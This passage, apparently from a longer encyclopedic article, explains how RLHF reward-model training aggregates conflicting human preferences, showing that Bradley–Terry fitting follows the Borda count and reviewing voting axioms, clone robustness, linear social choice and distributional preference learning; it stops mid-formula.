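# Voting and bridging rules as training objectives for AI systems that serve conflicting groups

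## Preference data, reward models and voting rules

Voting rules and bridging rules combine the judgements of people who disagree. Used as training objectives, they determine which response a language model learns to give when parts of the public want different answers. A voting rule turns the preferences of everyone consulted into a collective choice, while a bridging rule gives a high score only to responses that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

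Interest in these rules comes from the way developers train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, which makes it fluent but does not make it follow instructions or avoid harm. Most people can say which of two responses is better, even though nobody can write down everything that makes a response good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects these judgements, fits a model that predicts them, and trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted score.

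A reward model gives each response one score, however many people gave their opinion. The score summarises a shared view if those people agree, but if they disagree, fitting it amounts to what Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call preference aggregation in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Fitting the score then fixes trade-offs between competing values without stating them. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such problems. It began with Borda and Condorcet in 18th-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argued in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that learning a reward falls largely within the theory's scope, so researchers can judge a training method by the standards that theorists apply to elections.

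### Collecting the judgements

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, people picked the best of four responses to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a larger version at OpenAI, which produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Theorists still analyse its three parts: comparisons, a reward model, and a policy trained on the reward.

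OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. They first wrote example responses for the model to learn to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking of K responses yielded K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or between 6 and 36. OpenAI told the contractors to work out what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, so their rankings were partly guesses about someone else's wishes.

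Labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, but this figure does not separate carelessness from real differences in values. The researchers also split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% on the training groups' labellers to 69.6% on the held-out group. That is decent evidence that the labellers had similar preferences, but weak evidence about anyone else, because they were a small, screened workforce. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers.

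A wider public contains communities, which here means groups of people whose judgements about responses are more similar to each other's than to outsiders'.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives a number to each response y to a prompt x. In InstructGPT it was itself a language model, with its last layer removed and an output that was a single number instead of text. To connect numbers to comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

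Pr(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary.

Training then looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Write y⁺ for the response that a labeller preferred and y⁻ for the one that the labeller rejected. The quantity to minimise, known as the Bradley–Terry loss, is

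L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ]

where E is the average over all the comparisons in the data. If the preferred response already has a much higher score, σ is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so the comparison adds almost nothing to the loss. If the rejected response has the higher score, the penalty grows with the size of the mistake.

If 100 labellers compare the same two responses and 56 choose the first, widening the gap between the first response's reward and the second's lowers 56 terms of the loss and raises 44. The loss on this pair alone is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing the first response is 56%, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(56/44), or about 0.24.

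Two different populations could have produced that gap. In one, all 100 people are nearly indifferent, and each picks the first response slightly more often than not. In the other, 56 people are certain that the first response is better and 44 are just as certain of the opposite. The loss is the same in both. According to Halpern and colleagues, the usual reading of RLHF assumes something like the first population, in which annotators are interchangeable and conflicting answers are noisy observations of a common truth. Pooling the answers is sensible on that assumption because errors tend to cancel. In the second population there are no errors to cancel, and pooling the answers amounts to a vote. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, therefore describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

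### Training the policy

The language model in training is a policy, written π(y | x): a probability for every response y to every prompt x. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for drifting from π₀, the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and rises as the policy shifts towards responses that the starting model would rarely give.

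The penalty is there because r is only an estimate. Labellers judged responses of the kind the starting model writes, so r is based on little data for responses that are very different, and a policy trained only to maximise r could produce responses that people dislike. In the notation of Ouyang and colleagues, a large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues use the inverse, so in their formulas a large β lets the policy move further away. The InstructGPT objective also had a term for predicting ordinary text, which protected the model's other skills and has no bearing on aggregation.

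This second formula has no term for individual labellers, so the only information the policy gets about who disagreed with whom, or how many did, is what the single score contains.

### Aggregation rules and their axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible profile (the full list of voters' ballots). The broader term "aggregation rule" covers any procedure that turns a preference profile into one choice, a ranking, a set of scores or a lottery. In training, annotators act as the voters and responses as the candidates.

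Reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. The encyclopedia gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate has the most first-place votes, eight, but the other 13 voters all rank her last. Another beats each rival in a one-to-one majority contest, with 11 votes to 10 in the closest. A third wins the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks her above another candidate. She gets 44 points, while the winner of the one-to-one contests gets 38. Borda and Condorcet disagreed over cases like this one, and theorists still disagree about them.

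Instead of arguing from single elections, social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are general conditions that a rule either meets or fails. Six of them recur in the literature on training:

- Anonymity: if two voters swap ballots, the outcome stays the same. Only the number of people who cast each ballot matters.
- Unanimity, also known as the Pareto principle: if every voter prefers one response to another, the rule ranks it higher.
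- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two responses depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Opinions about any further response make no difference.
- Condorcet consistency: if some response beats every other in a one-to-one majority contest (a Condorcet winner), the rule selects it. The axiom is silent where no such response exists, for instance when majorities run in a cycle.
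- Independence of clones: adding or removing a near-copy of a response never affects whether some member of that group of copies wins, nor whether any response outside the group does.
- Strategyproofness: no voter can ever get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences.

Anonymity is less straightforward as a minimum requirement for a fair rule than it appears. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat a deployed AI system as itself a voting rule, and observe that a system that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity. They add that people whom a system affects more may deserve more weight, which anonymity forbids.

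Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that voting methods most often break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the Borda count breaks it. Seven voters all rank the same candidate last, and the other three candidates score 15, 14 and 13. Four voters then move the last candidate up a little, and the other three scores become 11, 12 and 13, respectively. The collective order of those three has reversed, even though no voter changed how they ranked them relative to each other.

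The economist Nicolaus Tideman, who introduced the independence of clones axiom, counted candidates as clones when no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins, clones split their supporters and hurt each other. Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, clones help each other, as *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) lists rules that avoid both effects, including Schulze's rule and a modified form of Tideman's "ranked pairs". Clones in elections are unusual or entered strategically, but they are common in AI training because a language model asked the same question ten times may give seven paraphrases of one answer.

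Misreporting can be simple. In another of the encyclopedia's Borda examples, five voters rank four candidates, and one voter's second choice beats her favourite by 10 points to 9. If she moves her second choice to the bottom of her ballot, it drops to 8 points and her favourite wins.

No aggregation rule has every property on the list, so choosing one means deciding which properties to give up. Arrow's theorem already shows that no rule can satisfy anonymity, unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives and always turn individual rankings of three or more alternatives into a collective ranking.

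### Rankings and strengths of preference

All six conditions apply to rules that take rankings as input. Rankings are ordinal information, which gives the order in which a person places the responses but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Cardinal information assigns each response a number, called a utility, and can therefore show that someone slightly prefers the first response to the second and strongly prefers both to the third. Utilities always imply a ranking, but many different sets of utilities imply the same ranking.

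Arrow deliberately confined his framework to ordinal information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he thought that even if one could measure the strength of each person's preferences, no one could say how much stronger one person's preference would have to be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Amartya Sen later extended the framework to utilities so that theorists could study what follows when such comparisons are possible.

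The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey about choices between two options. A person's stake is the difference in utility to her between the two options. If all stakes are equal, a simple majority produces the greatest total utility. If they differ, the greatest total comes from weighting each vote by the voter's stake, so a small group with much to lose can rightly outvote a large one that hardly cares.

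Standard preference data do not record how much people care about the outcome. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong, opposite views, because both produce a 50–50 division. This is easy to miss because a reward score is a number and looks like a utility. When people are sure of their choices, the gap between two scores reflects how many people prefer each response, not how strongly they prefer it.

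### Three communities and three responses

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A prompt touches on a dispute that divides the public, and there are three candidate responses. P is written to suit community A, Q to suit community B, and M takes a middle position that suits community C. Everyone within a community has the same utilities, scaled from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best.

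| Community | Share of the population | Utility of P | Utility of M | Utility of Q | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | P, M, Q |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Q, M, P |
| C | 14% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | M, Q, P |

If the annotators mirror the population and each reports her true preference on every pair, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Pair | Who prefers the first response | Majority |
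|---|---|---|
| P over M | A | 56% |
| P over Q | A | 56% |
| M over Q | A and C | 70% |

Methods that use only rankings or pairwise choices have no access to the utilities. If M were worth 0.9 to community A instead of 0.4, A would lose very little by accepting it, but the rankings in the first table and the percentages in the second would stay the same. The common scale from 0 to 1 is also an assumption. It treats the distance between best and worst as equally important to everybody, which Arrow would have rejected.

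Which response wins depends on the voting rule, and even training with the Bradley–Terry loss is not neutral. To reproduce the majorities for P over M and M over Q, the scores would need gaps of 0.24 and 0.85. P would then score 1.09 above Q, which corresponds to 75% of people preferring P to Q, but the true figure is 56%. No three scores fit all three percentages, so the fitted scores must misstate some of them. With enough data and a flexible enough model, their order matches the Borda count.

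## The Borda count inside standard preference training

Bradley–Terry training follows the Borda count, so it puts M first in the example, although 56% of the population would choose P over either alternative. A developer who pools labels from people who disagree is in effect using the Borda count, whether or not they meant to choose that rule.

### The theorem

Fix one prompt and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. Write w(y, z) for the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. The Borda score of y is its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn response:

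Borda(y) = E[ w(y, z) ], with z drawn from D

When all candidates are equally likely, this average ranks them in the same order as the points in a Borda election.

Now suppose that the developer draws both responses in each pair from D, collects unlimited comparisons, and may give each response any score at all. If the scores r minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, then

r(y) > r(z) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(z)

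With unlimited comparisons, the developer knows the true share w for every pair. Free scores mean that the developer can raise one response's score without changing the others. Real reward models only approximate this condition, because a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters. The loss must also reach its minimum at finite scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) guarantees this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores, and proves that the ranking still follows the Borda count.

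### The proof

Take one response, y, and ask how the loss changes when its score rises slightly while all other scores stay fixed. For a comparison between y and z, the loss averaged over the population is

−w(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (1 − w(y, z)) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))

Its derivative with respect to r(y) is

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − w(y, z)

This is the share of people that the model predicts will prefer y, minus the share that actually does. At the minimum, these differences must average to zero over all the responses z that y might face. Otherwise, a small change to r(y) would lower the loss further. The average predicted share therefore equals the average true share, which is the Borda score:

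Borda(y) = E[ σ(r(y) − r(z)) ]

The right-hand side is the predicted win rate of a response with reward r(y). The formula is the same for every response and always increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa. The penalty on squared rewards adds another term that increases with r(y), so the same argument applies.

In the running example, M wins an average of (0.44 + 0.70)/2 = 0.57 of the vote against the other two responses, P wins 0.56, and Q wins (0.44 + 0.30)/2 = 0.37. Solving the equations gives M a reward 0.03 above P's and 0.55 above Q's. The predictions compare with the truth as follows.

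| Pair | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| M over P | 44% | 50.7% |
| M over Q | 70% | 63.3% |
| P over Q | 56% | 62.7% |

Every prediction is wrong by almost seven percentage points, but the errors cancel for each response. M averages 57% in both columns. The fitted model predicts that a narrow majority prefers M to P, but the real majority prefers P. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that the best fit to a single pair always puts the majority's choice ahead, so the reversal comes from fitting several pairs with one set of scores.

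Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed that the results came from a Bradley–Terry model, so one set of scores fit every pair and there was no conflict to resolve. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, in a paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied it to RLHF, where the Bradley–Terry assumption usually fails because annotators want different things.

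In the idealised case where training can reach any policy, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). M has the highest reward, so its probability grows by the largest factor relative to the starting model. M can still be less likely than P if the starting model rarely produced it.

### When the majority's favourite loses

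In the example, P is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of a majority. The Borda count can pass over such a response because it also counts how each response does against the losers. M beats Q by 40 points, while P beats Q by only 12. That difference outweighs P's 12-point win over M.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example. Three of five people rank blue first, red second and green last. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red gets 7 Borda points and blue gets 6, so a policy trained in the usual way would lean towards red although most of the group prefers blue.

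The result also depends on which responses the developer samples. So far, P, M and Q have each made up a third of the candidates. If Q instead makes up a share q, and a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, M's Borda score exceeds P's by 0.14q − 0.06(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 30%. If the developer's starting model wrote Q slightly less often, P could therefore come first, even though no annotator had changed her mind. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and near-copies of a response can cause the same kind of shift.

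If majorities form a cycle, the learned rewards can completely hide the disagreement. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two to one. No set of rewards can reproduce these results. Each response has a Borda score of one half, so the optimum gives all three the same reward, just as it would if everybody were indifferent.

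### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers sometimes change the voting rule by discarding some of the votes before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise.

This follows from the theorem. Once the developer has replaced each percentage with a majority label, w(y, z) is 1 if y beats z in the majority vote and 0 if it loses. The average of these values is the proportion of contests that y wins. Ranking responses by the number of majority contests they win is the Copeland rule. In the example, P wins two contests, M wins one and Q wins none, so P comes first.

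If every label for a pair favours the same option, widening the gap between the two scores always reduces the loss, so there is no finite optimum, as An and colleagues show. Training therefore needs regularisation to stop the scores from growing, such as a penalty on large scores or stopping early. With the penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, the theorem applies again and the ranking is P, M, Q.

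The Copeland rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but it ignores the size of each majority, so 51% counts as much as 99%. If community A shrank from 56% to 49% of the population, M would win both of its contests and P would lose both. The 44% who rank P last have no effect on the outcome as long as they remain a minority.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) likens reward-model training in general to computing Copeland winners rather than to a Borda election. That comparison holds for majority labels, but training on the population's full percentages gives the Borda ranking. Dong and colleagues cite a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency if a single evaluator labels each pair. This is compatible with the Borda result because a single label is automatically the majority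 label for its pair, so the data resemble majority-labelled data. But that evaluator may disagree with most of the public, so consistency with the recorded labels does not guarantee consistency with the public's majorities.

A developer can also change the rule without changing the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that both the Borda and Copeland rankings can be calculated from the pairwise percentages, so a developer could first train a model to predict the percentages and choose a rule afterwards. Plurality cannot be calculated this way, because the percentages do not determine how many people rank each response first. Among rules that award points by rank, only the Borda count can be calculated from the percentages.

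An and colleagues instead change the loss function, proposing one loss meant to approximate the Copeland rule and another for the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. Both losses level off as the gap between two scores grows, so becoming more confident about a correctly ordered pair reduces the loss very little. Their experiments use synthetic preferences. The Copeland claim looks stronger than the proofs behind it, which show that the loss gets the majority's direction right for one pair taken alone. As the smoothing goes to zero, however, both losses amount to counting the votes that the ranking contradicts, which is Kemeny's objective. The two rules agree when the majorities have no cycles or ties, but they can differ in a cycle, and it is doubtful that the Copeland loss follows the Copeland rule there.

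### Broad acceptability or blandness

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong but narrower support. M is broadly acceptable in that nobody ranks it last, while 44% of the population rank P last and 56% rank Q last. When one response has to serve everyone, it is reasonable to avoid responses that so many people rank last.

Halpern and colleagues credit Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki with the standard objection that the Borda count rewards mediocrity. A dull response that many people rank in the middle can beat a distinctive one that some love and others hate. An and Du suggest that this could be one reason chatbots feel like "the safe average", alongside deliberate safety training. They infer this from the theorem and do not measure how much of the effect comes from aggregation. Annotators might prefer cautious answers, in which case almost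 any voting rule would produce them.

Defenders of the Borda count can reply that a distinctive response has to be imposed on the people who dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, because whoever feels most strongly would have the most influence. A small group with violent views would be hard to outvote.

This defence is weaker than it appears, because a response can rank in the middle and still be unacceptable. If M's utility to community A fell from 0.4 to 0.05, A would find M almost as bad as Q, but M would still win.

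### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context if the developer pools the labels without it. The labelling standard is also hidden context when some annotators judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness. The same framework covers random mistakes and facts that only the annotator can see.

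One example is a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves the majority a small inconvenience, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford university. Averaging utilities would favour mentioning the grant, but the Borda count does not.

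In the same paper's formula, a response's expected utility is the average of the utilities that people assign to it. Its Borda score is the average after each person's utility is replaced with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the candidates. A student for whom the grant information is vital therefore contributes the same amount to its Borda score as one who only slightly prefers it, because both rank it first.

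Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by expected utility if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each. This is a fair model of careless labelling, but it rarely fits conflicts between communities, because the people who value P most also tend to value Q least.

The Borda count and average utility can favor different responses even when the majority in every pairwise contest prefers the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. The second has a utility of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the response with the higher average in each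 pair. But the second response wins the Borda count because it gets an average of 65% of the vote against the other two, while the first gets 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by expected utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. In the running example, P ranks above M because its average utility is 0.56 and M's is 0.51. If M were worth 0.9 to community A, its average would be 0.79 and it would rank above P. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so any method that always returns the same ranking for the same comparisons must be wrong in at least one of them.

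### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposal was to make the disagreement visible. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and computes the probability that someone prefers y to z as

Φ( (μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread is meant to indicate that people judge the response differently, and it should remain even with unlimited data.

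They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts originally revealed which standard applied. To hide this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so the experiment contained more hidden conflict than the original dataset. They trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

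| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
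| The same, judged by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did detect the conflict. In the version that predicts a mean and standard deviation, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness, 77% when all concerned harmlessness, and 53% when the two kinds of label were combined.

Learning a distribution did not by itself make the models safer. When responses were ranked in the ordinary way, both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from a different, cautious aggregation rule, which ranks responses by the 1st percentile of their scores and so penalises any response that scores very badly by one of the standards. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them, so the results are indirect evidence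 about how a finished system would behave.

The method is also limited when the hidden context is a person's community, because its formula treats the scores of two responses as independent draws. A member of community A who gives P a high score will reliably give Q a low one, and separate distributions for P and Q cannot represent that pattern. Later work therefore tries to learn which judgements go together. An and Du describe PAL, which places preferences in a shared space and learns reward functions for individuals or groups. Halpern and colleagues review other methods, which fit either one reward model per group of annotators or a set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's percentages. They also report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator, rather than one, are enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population.

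These methods keep information that a single score loses, which a developer can use to give different users different responses. When everyone must receive the same response, the developer still has to choose a rule for combining the groups' scores.

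## What changes when a voting rule becomes a reward

An election applies a voting rule once, to a short list of candidates that every voter has ranked. A developer who uses the same rule as a reward has no such list and only incomplete rankings. A language model writes the candidate responses, and a single function scores them all. An optimiser then pushes the model towards the highest-scoring responses, mostly on prompts that no annotator has seen and for people whose preferences were never collected. Any of these steps can change the outcome even if no one's preferences change, so a model trained on the rule may not satisfy the axioms that the rule satisfies in an election.

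### Near-copies among generated candidates

A training set contains the responses that the starting model wrote and the developer kept, so some answers appear in many more paraphrases than others. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer can often find and merge exact copies, but that responses giving the same answer in a different order or at greater length are harder to handle.

Suppose the starting model in the running example writes P twice in slightly different words, and everyone is indifferent between the two versions. The table below shows how each response's average share of the vote against the other candidates changes. The last column shows the result if the model repeats M instead.

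| Response | No copies | One copy of P | One copy of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.560 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
| M | 0.570 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| Q | 0.370 | 0.393 | 0.347 |

Adding one copy of P puts P first, because P gets 50% of the vote against the copy and M gets only 44%. Adding a copy of M also puts P first, because P gets 56% against the copy and M gets 50%. Copying a response therefore doesn't always help it. M led because it beat Q by a large margin, and that win has less weight when Q makes up a smaller part of the sample.

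Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the independence of clones axiom to this setting. They measure how similar two responses are by a distance, such as the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, when a response very close to an existing one is added, the new response gets nearly the same reward as the original and the rewards of all the earlier responses barely change. This requirement is stronger than the electoral axiom because it protects every response's reward, not just the winner. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails it because, as the table shows, the rewards depend on average win rates, which a copy can shift.

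Their remedy is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. Let c(y) be the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. As before, w(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The weighted loss is

L(r) = −Σ c(y) · c(z) · w(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ c(y) · r(y)²

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. If P, M and Q each cover a third of the space, then P and its copy get a weight of one sixth each. Counting a response's contest with itself as a tie, M's weighted average is 0.547 and P's is 0.54, with or without the copy.

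Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's preferences change smoothly with distance. That assumption would fail if an embedding placed a sentence close to its negation. The weighting removes the influence of accidental repetition, but the result now depends partly on the developer's choice of embedding, distance and reference space. In the running example, M comes first only if Q's weight is above 30%, so with the same judgements, M wins under an embedding in which Q covers 35% of the space but loses under one in which Q covers 25%.

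Procaccia and colleagues also ran a case study in which language models acted as annotators and judged answers to a single prompt. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. This supports the theory, but the study used only one prompt and no human annotators, so it can't show how often near-copies change the result in real training.

### One function for every response

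The Borda theorem relies on free scores, but the shared parameters of a real reward model are what allow it to score responses that nobody has judged. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which each response y has a fixed list of features φ(y) and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = θ · φ(y)

With a linear reward, the developer chooses only the weights θ. Ge and colleagues call the study of voting rules whose output must come from a linear reward "linear social choice". This restriction rules out many rankings. For example, if three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature, but not in the other four orders.

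Their theorem shows that the best-fitting linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference, even when the developer knows everyone's full ranking. For any convex loss that never falls as a mistake gets bigger and that is lower for some correct ordering than for a tie, there are features and a population for which this happens. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

The proof starts with three responses, R, S and T. Suppose 75% of people want more of both features and weight them equally, while the other 25% only want less of feature 1. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of T, T′, has slightly less of feature 1 and slightly more of feature 2. The numbers below are for the Bradley–Terry loss.

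| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Utility to the 75% | Utility to the 25% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1.51 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.76 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T′ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Everyone prefers T′ to T, but T gets the higher reward. The three main responses split the population 75–25 on every pair, so the best scores for them are evenly spaced. Their values on feature 1 are already evenly spaced, so the fit gives that feature a weight of about 0.76 and gives feature 2 almost none. T and T′ are so similar that getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss, so the large differences between the other responses determine the weights, which in turn determine the order of T and T′.

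A linear reward with equal weights on the two features would respect the unanimous preference for T′ over T and reproduce the majority's ranking of all six responses. Minimising the loss produces a different reward because the loss depends on the size of the score gaps as well as on the order. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When people disagree, very large scores increase the loss, which limits the total separation between scores. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on how that separation is distributed.

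Keeping only the majority's label for each pair does not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues show that it lets a linear reward reproduce the majority ranking whenever one exists and is linear, but that no linear rule using only majority labels can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. If no linear reward can match all the majorities, the rule must reverse some of them. Because the label is the same whether 51% or 100% of people agree, the rule may reverse a unanimous preference.

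They propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it looks for responses that some linear reward could put there while keeping the places already filled and respecting every unanimous preference. Among these, it picks the one that wins the most majority contests. The rule satisfies four axioms:

- Unanimity.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the rule returns that ranking.
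- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of the voters rank first comes first.
- Winner monotonicity: the top response never loses its place because a voter moves it up her ballot.

A computer can carry out the procedure efficiently, and the developer needs to know only which preferences are unanimous and which way each majority goes. But Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's own ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's score and making the total correction as small as possible. With the corrections, the scores satisfy unanimity and majority consistency for any population. (They also report an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' original proof, which is easy to fix and leaves the theorem intact.)

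The corrections apply only to particular responses in the data, but a policy in training generates new responses, which only the linear part of the reward can score. That part can still violate the axioms, so Nasipuri and colleagues also penalise it for each comparison it gets wrong. On a deliberation dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model. The improvement is modest, but the result also shows that violations occur with real preferences and not only in constructed examples.

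Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two and bounded parameters. Their proof for polynomials of degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. Two groups, with two thirds and one third of the votes, disagree about every pair of responses except one. With this many responses, only one polynomial fits the best scores, and the two responses in the agreed pair are so close together that this polynomial determines their order.

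They conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The counterexamples get bigger as the reward model does, so the theorems give little indication of how often a very large model would reverse a unanimous preference in practice.

Large populations are almost never unanimous, which is a fair objection to the axiom. Halpern and colleagues accept this but treat the axiom as a minimum requirement, one that every standard voting rule meets in ordinary elections. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because these often agree. A reward model that violates the axiom could then prefer a response that is both less helpful and more toxic.

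More detailed features also have a drawback. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from majority cycles, which no single score can reproduce, and it can grow because finer distinctions reveal more cycles. In experiments with preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

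### Small gaps under strong optimisation

A ranking is enough to settle an election, but the size of the gaps between scores also matters when a developer trains a policy. No small shift of probability from one response to another can improve the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. This means that r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) must be the same for every response, which gives

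π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses y and z, the ratio of their probabilities is therefore

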